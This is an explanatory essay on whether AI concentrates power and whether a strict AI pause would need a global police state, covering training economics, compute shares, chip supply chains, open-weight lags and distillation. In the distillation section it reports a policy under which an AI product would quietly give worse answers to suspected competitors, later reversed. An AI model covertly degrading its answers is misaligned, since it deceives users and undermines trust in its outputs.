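# Is AI inherently centralising, and does strict AI regulation require concentrated state power?

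## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming, translating, planning and recognising faces. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. Two claims about power recur in debates over what to do about AI. The first is that AI inherently concentrates power among a few people or organisations. The second is that strict control of AI, especially a halt to its development, could work only under a global state with totalitarian features.

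Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes both claims. At a debate in January 2018, he called cryptocurrency "libertarian" and AI "communist" (Stanford News, *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics*, 2018). In the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, the second half of a filmed interview from October 2024, he said that stopping people from programming AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". His latest version of the claim about regulation is religious. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay in which Thiel and his co-author, Sam Wolfe, treat worldwide treaties, harmonised rules and AI moratoriums as the institutions that the Antichrist, a ruler promising peace and safety, would need. Lichtenberg objects that this portrait happens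 to fit everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments. That is a fair point about Thiel's motive, but it doesn't bear on whether his claim is true.

Others reach one claim or the other without theology, including three participants in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI. Quintin Pope defended the first claim, arguing that AI systems are easier to control than people and that building them favours the rich, but did not assume that regulation always makes things worse. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, defended a version of the second, that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though Barnett called this conclusion uncertain. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, doubted that a global pause would ever happen, but thought the machinery for enforcing one would raise the risk of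 permanent tyranny.

The two claims are in some tension. If only a few places can produce advanced AI, a regulator has only those places to watch, and the case for watching everyone is weaker. The police state Barnett describes depends on the opposite expectation, that training will become so cheap that almost anyone could do it. Someone who holds both claims, as Thiel does, must mean different things by "centralising" in each or be talking about different decades.

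### Building and running a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training finds good values for those numbers. As Belrose explains it, an algorithm works out which small change to the weights would most improve the network's performance, makes that change, and repeats this until performance stops improving. The trained weights are stored as a file. Running the trained model to answer a question or do a job is called inference.

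Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests to somebody who does. Some developers publish the weights, making the model open-weight, while others keep them and sell access over the internet. A person who downloads the weights usually doesn't get the training data or the machines needed to produce them.

Compute is the computing power used for training and inference. Its smallest unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and people measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. In 2023 Barnett put the price of 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) at about $1 million. AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At that speed, one H100 would take more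 than thirty years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand of them, connected in a data centre, would take about twelve days at peak speed but closer to a month in practice, because chips sit idle much of the time until data reaches them. Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents".

A developer pays to train a model before anyone uses it. Running the trained model (inference) costs little per request, but every request adds to the total. So the number of organisations able to train a model can be very different from the number able to run it.

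A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far, so the frontier moves as models improve. When chips get cheaper, more people can build models that match the frontier of a few years ago, but not necessarily today's, because the leaders can buy the cheaper chips too. Much of the disagreement about whether AI is "spreading" arises because one side is thinking of a fixed level of capability and the other is thinking of the frontier.

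### Who builds, who uses and who gains power

"AI is centralising" can mean that few organisations can build frontier models, that few people can use them, or that the models give some people more power over others. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found a similar ambiguity in companies' promises to "democratise" AI. The companies variously meant spreading its use, its development, its profits or its governance, which is the say over what people may do with it. These aims can conflict, because a public with a real say might well choose to restrict access.

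Stability AI and a few research partners produced Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Anyone who accepts the licence terms may download it, alter it and run it at home on a consumer graphics card, and the company has no practical way of recalling the copies. Production was therefore concentrated, even though use is widespread. Who gains power over whom is a separate question. A hobbyist can use the model to make ten fake photographs of a politician, but a propaganda office can make ten thousand and already has the staff and channels to put them in front of voters, so equal access to the model widens the gap in power between them.

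A chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers may be used very widely, perhaps by a billion people, yet the developer can change the model overnight or cut off anyone it likes. Use can also be narrow while the benefits are broad. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs that could also help someone design poisons. A few licensed researchers might operate it, and everybody could still take the medicines it helped discover.

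Thiel's remarks shift between these meanings. Stanford News explained his 2018 line about communism by pointing to AI's connection with "large data collection across societies", which concerns power over people. In December 2025, in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’*, he complained that AI seemed concentrated on bigger companies, so that a few of them might capture much of the return. This more tentative remark concerns who gets the benefits. If three companies took all the profit while no government could read anyone's messages, that would support the second remark and count against the first.

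### Inherent, or true at present

Here, a tendency is inherent if it follows from the technology under any likely laws and markets. The definition is limited to likely laws because sufficiently peculiar ones could undo almost anything. A tendency that follows from this year's chip prices, a subsidy or a few companies' business choices exists now but may not last. A tendency has a good claim to be inherent if it would survive changes in laws, prices and algorithms. For example, it would have to persist if the law made data centre owners rent chips to everyone on equal terms, if chips cost a tenth as much, or if somebody found a training method that needed a hundredth of the compute.

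Computers once looked centralising. Boaz Barak (2026) recalls in *All Watched Over* that in the 1960s they were large machines from companies such as IBM, and that a group of Californian hobbyists wanted small, cheap ones and ended up with the Apple II and the personal computer. An observer in 1965 who called computing centralising would have been right about who owned the machines, but that pattern of ownership depended on their price, so it was not inherent to computing.

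Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, does not expect AI to repeat that history by itself. The known way to make models more capable is to use more compute, data and electricity, so the systems are getting bigger. Barak worries that concentrated power could be the "default path" but denies that it is inevitable, because people and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency for individual autonomy. They do have that choice, which is a reason to think the outcome is open, but Barak says little about which laws would change it or what those laws would sacrifice. Many people who call AI centralising mean only that it concentrates power by default, a possibility Barak accepts.

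*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), drew a finer distinction. It described technologies as "inherently political" if they "appear to require, or to be strongly compatible with" particular relations of power. Requiring is a much stronger relation than being compatible, but one of Winner's cases shows how strong the weaker relation can be. A mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, cost more than $50,000. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about four thousand to about six hundred, while the tonnage rose. Winner thought machines of that size and price were compatible only with highly concentrated farming. On the test above, though, the concentration was contingent, because it depended partly on the price and partly on public research that, as Winner says, had favoured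 large agribusiness for decades. A cheaper machine, or one that growers shared, might have left more of them in business. But contingent concentration can still be large and hard to reverse, and in this case about 3,400 growers had gone.

Winner also quotes an earlier claim, about nuclear power, that resembles the second one. The environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote that safe reliance on nuclear power as the main source of energy "may be possible only in a totalitarian state". France has drawn most of its electricity from reactors since the 1980s and has remained a democracy, so the prediction looks wrong. The claim about AI could still be right, because AI models, unlike reactors, can be downloaded.

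### How much regulation, and how much state

"Strict regulation" covers policies that ask very different things of whoever has to enforce them.

| Degree of regulation | What developers may do | What the enforcer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Build what they like, but publish safety plans and report accidents | Whether known companies are telling the truth |
| Licensing | Build above some threshold only with permission | Who in the country is training large models |
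| Verified slowdown | Advance at a limited pace | Whether every party to the deal, including rival countries, is keeping to the limit |
| Indefinite halt | Build nothing more capable until the rule changes | Whether anyone anywhere is doing so, for as long as the ban lasts |

Verification means checking that a party keeps a rule without relying on its word. A halt, as distinct from a slowdown, is an open-ended ban on developing more capable AI. Barnett defines an "indefinite pause" as one that delays the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and has no predictable expiry, though it need not be permanent. He objected to that kind of pause, but he was undecided about a brief one and thought that many other forms of regulation might be desirable, so citing him against licensing or reporting rules misrepresents his position.

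State power can be concentrated to different degrees. A national regulator acts under one country's laws, and that country's courts and voters can limit its power. A treaty with inspectors binds the governments that join and lets outsiders check on them, but governments can refuse to join or can withdraw. A world state could impose its decisions on every country, though it might still have elections, courts and newspapers. It would be totalitarian only if it also monitored and directed nearly all of life and allowed no independent centre of power. Thiel distrusts even a world state that isn't totalitarian. He told the Hoover Institution's interviewer that it would be "a power with no check" because there would be nowhere outside it to go. That is a reason to fear that a world state would turn into something worse, but it doesn't show that AI regulation requires one.

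Each step up this scale needs its own evidence. If a licensing law needs inspectors, it follows only that a country needs inspectors. If governments would be tempted to cheat on an AI treaty, it follows only that the treaty needs checks and penalties. To conclude that a world state is necessary, one must also show that checks and penalties would fail. To conclude that the world state must be totalitarian, one needs the further premise that the likely offenders include private people with ordinary computers, whom no one could catch without watching everybody. Barnett gives separate premises for these steps, but most people who use the argument do not.

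Barnett says that a long halt would require a police state. Thiel argues in his 2026 essay, as Lichtenberg reports it, that treaties and moratoriums build the apparatus a world ruler would later take over, which could be true even if no treaty required such a ruler. Belrose makes an intermediate claim about added risk. One could answer Barnett by describing a way to enforce a halt without a police state, but assessing Thiel's claim requires evidence about whether modest controls tend to grow.

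Barnett points to Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out, and to the United States, where building reactors stayed legal but regulators tightened the rules so much that nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a partial transcript of Thiel's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, gives a similar account. He says the spread of nuclear weapons seemed to leave a choice between an unfair double standard among nations and a one-world government, and the compromise was to regulate so heavily that new plants became too expensive to build. If these accounts are right, regulation came close to a ban in both countries while the states enforcing it remained ordinary national governments. But they were restricting reactors only on their own soil, and other countries kept building them.

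## Do the costs of building AI favour a few producers?

The argument that AI is inherently centralising usually starts with the high cost of training a model and the low cost of each use. A producer whose model is used more can spread the training cost across more uses, and this economy of scale gives large producers an advantage over small ones.

The average cost per use is F/q + c, where F is the cost of training, q is the number of times customers use the model, and c is the cost of serving one more use. Suppose training costs $1 billion, each use costs a fifth of a cent to serve, and customers want a trillion uses before the model goes out of date. One firm serving everybody spends $3 billion, or 0.3 cents per use. If four firms each train an equally good model and serve a quarter of the customers, the three extra training runs raise total spending to $6 billion and double the average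 cost to 0.6 cents.

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the entire demand more cheaply than several could. If each firm has a fixed cost F and a cost c per unit, one firm needs F + cQ to serve a total demand of Q, and n firms need nF + cQ. A single firm is therefore cheaper whenever there is a fixed cost, so many markets meet the definition. Fiction meets it, because writing a novel is a fixed cost and printing another copy is cheap, yet nobody expects one novelist to supply the whole market. Whether one firm is likely to dominate depends on how large F is relative to cQ, and on whether customers think one firm's product is as good as another's.

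| Total demand | Cost of each training run | Average cost, one firm | Average cost, four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion uses | $1 billion | 0.30 cents | 0.60 cents |
| 10 trillion uses | $1 billion | 0.21 cents | 0.24 cents |
| 10 trillion uses | $10 billion | 0.30 cents | 0.60 cents |

If demand grows tenfold and training costs stay the same, the single firm's advantage nearly disappears, but it returns if developers respond by spending ten times as much on training. Unlike a water company, which can't win customers by building a mains network ten times as expensive, an AI developer can win them by spending more on training, and a growing market gives it a reason to.

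OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and training and serving users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. If four identical firms each spent one unit on research and one on serving users, they would spend eight units in total. A single firm could do the research once and serve all their users for five units, saving nearly 40%. This probably overstates the waste, because rival laboratories try different ideas. And if the single firm charged 60% more than its costs, customers would be no better off than before.

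### A forecast from 2023

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) used this reasoning to forecast competition in foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many jobs. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had cost an estimated $100 million or more to train. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly and end up with one or a few producers, with much stronger competition among less capable models.

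Besides the cost of training, Vipra and Korinek pointed to economies of scope, which exist when one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could. The same language model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code, so a developer that has paid for it can enter both markets for little more than the cost of adapting it. Early movers had also secured scarce chips and engineers, and developers were becoming secretive about their methods. Still, Vipra and Korinek did not think the costs of 2023 would keep newcomers out for long, and expected the serious barrier to come with much larger models.

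Developers have since built much larger models. The forecast looks right that there would be "a small number" of producers, but so far they have not narrowed to one. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000. Compute is an imperfect measure of market share, but a natural monopoly should produce a more uneven distribution. The largest had less than three times the compute of the smallest, and the estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind are uncertain enough that either could have been ahead. Elon Musk founded xAI only in 2023, so entry was possible for someone who could raise many billions of dollars.

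The ranking of the leading AI companies has also changed. OpenAI was the clear leader in mid-2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) records that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By May it was reportedly approaching $45 billion. Anthropic achieved this growth with perhaps two-thirds of OpenAI's compute.

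Meanwhile, the cost of taking part has risen enormously. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented compute in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer would therefore have to fund a whole research programme, and F has to include all of that spending.

There are signs of consolidation too. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But OpenAI was roughly quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock tripled, and Anthropic was probably growing even faster. In Epoch AI's deliberately simple projection, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep up that difference in growth would have about 80% within five years. That would be much closer to what Vipra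 and Korinek feared, though there would still be two producers rather than one.

### What a larger training run buys

This spending makes sense only if larger training runs produce better models. They do, because a larger network can represent more patterns and more training data gives it more patterns to learn. Developers therefore increase both together, and the compute required grows with the product of the two. As compute increases, a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, in which error is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. If that power were −0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%, and cutting the remaining error by another 11% would take ten times as much again.

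Returns diminish steeply by that measure. But customers pay for finished work rather than predicted text, and small gains in accuracy at each step can add up to large ones over a long job. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a thirty-step job without a mistake about 40% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete 74% of such jobs. So successive improvements in prediction can get smaller while their value to customers grows, at least for a while.

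The effect on concentration is therefore hard to predict. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is only one step behind on the curve, which is encouraging for followers. But if buyers will pay far more for the model that finishes the job, one step may be enough for the leader to take most of the revenue.

Compute alone doesn't secure the lead. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged its models to be behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic at writing software independently. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented and was still spending heavily to catch up. Google and Meta use much of their hardware for other things, such as choosing which posts and adverts to show people, which weakens this evidence.

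Developers can't keep scaling up their models at this pace for long. Vipra and Korinek cited a projection in which the compute for a single model would cost more than the entire output of the United States by 2036. Capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers are using most of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require that spending to more than double annually. It expects them to slow down, dominate the industry, or both. A slowdown would give followers time to catch up, unless the leaders had already secured the chips that followers need.

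### Advantages that feed on themselves

Some advantages grow with use, and these could turn a small lead into a permanent one. The usual example is user data. Conversations with a chatbot can help to train its successor, so the most popular chatbot might improve fastest and become more popular still. Vipra and Korinek thought this effect minor in 2023, and events since then support their view. Around a billion people use OpenAI's products, and that did not stop Anthropic's rise. Google's stores of searches, emails and documents may be worth more, but Google had those all along. The most useful data for a particular business often belongs to the business itself. In Vipra and Korinek's example, a shoe manufacturer keeps its sales records whichever model it uses. Developers can also generate artificial training data, but doing so takes compute, so those short of data may need more chips.

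Few people know how to build a frontier model, and newcomers have to pay a premium to hire them from the leaders. In 2025, for example, Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages. This makes entry expensive, but it also spreads knowledge, because researchers take what they know with them when they leave. Google's history suggests that having talented researchers doesn't secure a lasting lead. Its engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to build a commercial success on it.

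AI that speeds up AI research is the most worrying possible source of lasting advantage. Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead of its rival, and its models then make its research 50% faster. Over the next year it does eighteen months' worth of work while the rival does twelve, so its lead grows to nine months. If it then has an even better model, the gap could widen faster the following year. Vipra and Korinek thought that models able to improve themselves would give lasting advantages only to companies that invested even more up front.

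A runaway lead like this requires the leader to keep its best model to itself, or at least have it well before its rivals do, because rivals can also use a model on sale for their research. The leader also needs enough chips to test the extra ideas. OpenAI already uses about half of its compute for research, so a laboratory with twice as many good ideas and the same number of chips may just have more ideas waiting to be tested. If AI did replace scarce engineers, the advantage would shift from whoever employs the best people to whoever can run the most copies of the best model. At the end of 2025 compute was spread fairly evenly among the leading developers, which makes a runaway lead less likely, but in one projection two of them take 80% of it, which would make such a lead more likely. Of the mechanisms here, this one is the most likely to reduce a handful of frontier developers to one,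 but it also has the shortest track record.

### Short-lived models and easy switching

When a model loses most of its value within months, a monopoly is harder to sustain because each new generation gives rivals another chance to overtake the leader. But a short life also makes the fixed cost harder to recover, which makes it harder for small producers to survive. In the earlier example, a firm could spread its $1 billion training cost over a trillion uses. If a better model arrives after a quarter of those uses, the training cost per use quadruples, as it did when four firms split the market.

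A better reply is that demand is growing. When use grows faster than the cost of research (F), the market has room for more firms, as the second row of the table shows. The share of OpenAI's compute that went to research fell from 2024 to 2025, so its use of compute to serve customers grew faster than F, even though F rose sharply. This is only weak evidence against monopoly, because it covers one company over two years.

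Switching between models also looks fairly easy. The big cloud companies offer models from several developers, including open-weight ones, so a business can often try another model without changing its cloud provider. Anthropic tripled its revenue in a quarter, which it could hardly have done if most buyers had been locked in to another developer. Vipra and Korinek worried in 2023 about companies that had built their whole business around one developer's model. That worry may return, because replacing a model that has been used in a company's accounts and software for a year is much harder than changing the model behind a chatbot.

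Price competition is the least reassuring of the replies. Several developers were giving their chatbots away in 2023, and prices for a given level of ability have fallen since. But if competition pushes the price down to c, the cost of one more use, firms earn nothing towards F and lose everything they spent on research. They can continue only while investors or a profitable parent company cover the losses. When that money runs short, weaker firms leave or merge, so a price war can be an early stage of concentration. Firms can avoid this if their models differ enough for each to charge more than c for what it does best.

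The making of frontier models looks inherently concentrated in a few firms, though not in one. Cheaper chips or more efficient training methods would not change that, because the leaders would have them too and would stay ahead as long as larger training runs gave better models. A law that forced cloud companies to rent chips to everyone on equal terms wouldn't change much either, because OpenAI and Anthropic already reached the frontier on rented chips, and most newcomers couldn't afford the rent. The frontier would open to many more producers only if extra compute stopped producing improvements that customers wanted. Behind the frontier, falling costs do let newcomers in, so concentration there is contingent, and Vipra and Korinek were right to predict strong competition.

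### The suppliers behind the developers

AI developers depend on suppliers, and some inputs have fewer suppliers than there are developers. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a newsletter essay hostile to most AI regulation, argues that data comes from the internet and many methods come from published papers, but getting a lot of AI chips requires a deal with one of two or three major suppliers. The point about hardware still holds, but the leading developers now keep many of their methods secret.

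**Cloud computing.** OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, mostly from cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI tracked chip purchases and found that five American companies (these three, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The richest companies are also increasing their lead in spending. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company together plan to invest over $600 billion in AI in 2026, The Decoder reports.

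Ownership on that scale could let a cloud company decide who gets to build AI. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Vipra and Korinek saw such deals as a threat to competition. OpenAI has since added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor SpaceXAI. The deal is worth up to $15 billion a year and also covers part of a second site. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held it at different times. Concentration here is contingent, because it comes from which companies had tens of billions of dollars to spend when the boom began, and others have since bought their way in. But it is still rising and may not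 be temporary.

**Chip design.** Gizmodo reports that Nvidia has 90% of the market for AI GPUs, the type of processor it sells. That figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute comes from chips designed by five companies: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. At the end of 2025, a single Amazon campus in Indiana was supplying Anthropic with Amazon-designed chips equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 40% of all the compute Anthropic used. So a developer can stay at the frontier while doing much of its work without Nvidia's chips. Designing an advanced chip and its software has a large fixed cost, so there will never be hundreds of suppliers, but Nvidia's share could fall because its biggest customers have both the money and the motive to reduce it.

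**Chip fabrication.** Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world market for made-to-order chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and the Chinese company SMIC was third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips, including those for cars and phones, so they are only a rough guide to who makes AI chips.

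A modern chip factory is a huge fixed cost, and a company that makes more chips also gets more practice at making them without defects. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes TSMC as increasingly open about the bargaining power that its technical lead and scale provide. Yet TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation, known as 2-nanometre, to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. Launching a chip is much easier than making millions of them cheaply, and neither company has yet noticeably reduced TSMC's market share. The costs make it likely that only a handful of companies will ever work at this level, but they don't make it inevitable that one company has nearly three-quarters of the market, as TSMC does now.

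**Lithography machines.** Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do it. The Decoder reports that ASML plans to build at least 60 of its standard machines in 2026, 36% more than in 2025. Fixed costs matter most here in the formula F/q + c, because q is only about sixty. A rival that won half the market would have to recover its development costs from about thirty machines a year, after years of earning nothing.

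This is the closest thing to a natural monopoly in the supply chain, and it would persist even with cheaper chips, better training methods and most of the laws likely to be passed. It also makes the supply chain attractive to anyone who wants to enforce limits on AI. But it is inherent in how advanced chips are made today, and only indirectly in AI. A different method of printing circuits would end it, even if neural networks worked the same way.

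### A company cut off from the chain

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't use these suppliers freely because US export controls restrict its access to advanced manufacturing. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite photographs to examine one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips the computers were likely to contain.

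The estimate for Horinger was about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about fourteen times as much computing capacity as Horinger.

China is short of good chips, but does not seem to be short of money or electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger data centre's cost at an estimated $6.4 billion and its power draw at 170 megawatts. It uses about two kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice what OpenAI's data centres needed at the end of 2025. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei is on course to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are weaker, and it can't get enough of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Nvidia has 73 times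 as much usable memory of this kind in 2026. Epoch AI expects that gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but also expects Nvidia to get much more computing out of each gigabyte, so Huawei would remain far behind.

The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is therefore partly a result of policy. Without export controls, Chinese companies could buy the same chips as American ones, and there would probably be more frontier developers, all relying on TSMC and ASML. The controls give China a strong reason to pay for a second supply chain that it might otherwise never have built. They concentrate frontier model development now, but will make the supply of chips less concentrated later if the Chinese effort succeeds. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, though worldwide demand for chips probably accounts for some of that.

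## Does AI spread once it has been built?

Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing and running it is cheap. That difference is the best argument that AI is a decentralising technology. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that AI could make people more equal. Training a second doctor takes as long as training the first, so doctors stay scarce, and whoever can afford to employ many of them has an advantage. Once a model has learned a skill, a second copy is nearly free. A village clinic could have the same diagnostic help as a private hospital, and the hospital would gain less from its bigger payroll. Quintin Pope, who thinks AI favours the rich overall, accepts this point and expects it to be one of the main limits on centralisation.

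Smith's argument concerns the use and benefits of AI. It can hold even if only a few people can build a frontier model, but only if those few let others run it or cannot stop them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, even its competitors can rent machines and sell access to the model. Analysts measure how quickly capability spreads this way by taking the best open-weight model's score on some index and checking how much earlier a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights) first reached it.

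Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

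Most other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked at how well that model's successor attacks and defends computer systems.

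| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models used to be much further behind closed ones. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, scored about 40 on a set of tests where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. The overall lag has since stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

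These figures count from the day a closed model went on sale. Laboratories have their models for some time before that, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than the figures show. The lag also grows between open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day for every day since then without a better open-weight model.

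### Learning from a larger model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger and usually larger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many problems, collects its answers, and trains the student to reproduce them. Each answer is a worked solution to the kind of task that customers pay for, and web pages contain few of these. The student's developer pays only for the answers, even if the teacher's developer spent heavily on trial and error to get such solutions.

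Epoch AI's figures suggest that a follower can catch up using far less compute. On its index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, released the previous July. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as much, though it labels the second estimate speculative. Distillation can't explain the whole difference, because improving methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability every year.

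Developers of closed models try to prevent distillation by rivals. According to a report published in November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest answers from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recounts that Anthropic went further than blocking accounts. It adopted a policy under which its product could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor, but reversed it after researchers objected.

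A follower that only copies can't overtake the leader, because it needs the leader's model to learn from, and a laboratory can keep its best model off the market. Anthropic did that with Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for general release. But the House report cites an American developer's finding that, only five months later, Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's.

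### Falling prices and models at home

People can benefit from a model they don't possess if access is cheap enough. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reports that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly sixty-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) puts the fall in the price of AI output at 98% a year, which is fifty-fold. Perhaps the price of a newly reached level of ability falls steeply in the first year, when rivals match it with smaller models, and then levels off as it approaches the cost of chips and electricity. The slower rate looks safer for a long-run forecast.

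Open weights help push prices down, because any company with suitable chips can sell access to the same model and none can charge much more than the cost of serving it. But in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, the first list-price rise that Mozilla recorded for an open-weight model.

A model that runs on its user's own device is harder to take away than a cheap subscription. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the whole model fits on the phone. Memory is the main obstacle for more general models, since the processor needs quick access to all the weights. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 550 gigabytes, while a high-end gaming card holds about 32. NVIDIA (2026) describes running "frontier-class" models on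 eight linked DGX Spark desktop machines. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory and costs several thousand dollars, so a small firm could afford all eight, but most households could not.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models small enough to run on one graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open-weight model of any size three points behind the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best model that runs on a single card 23 points behind. Someone who runs AI at home therefore gives up much more capability by using a small model than by using an open one.

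### Who uses open-weight models?

The House committee chairs said American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and because no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so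 sales figures are a poor measure of how far these models have spread.

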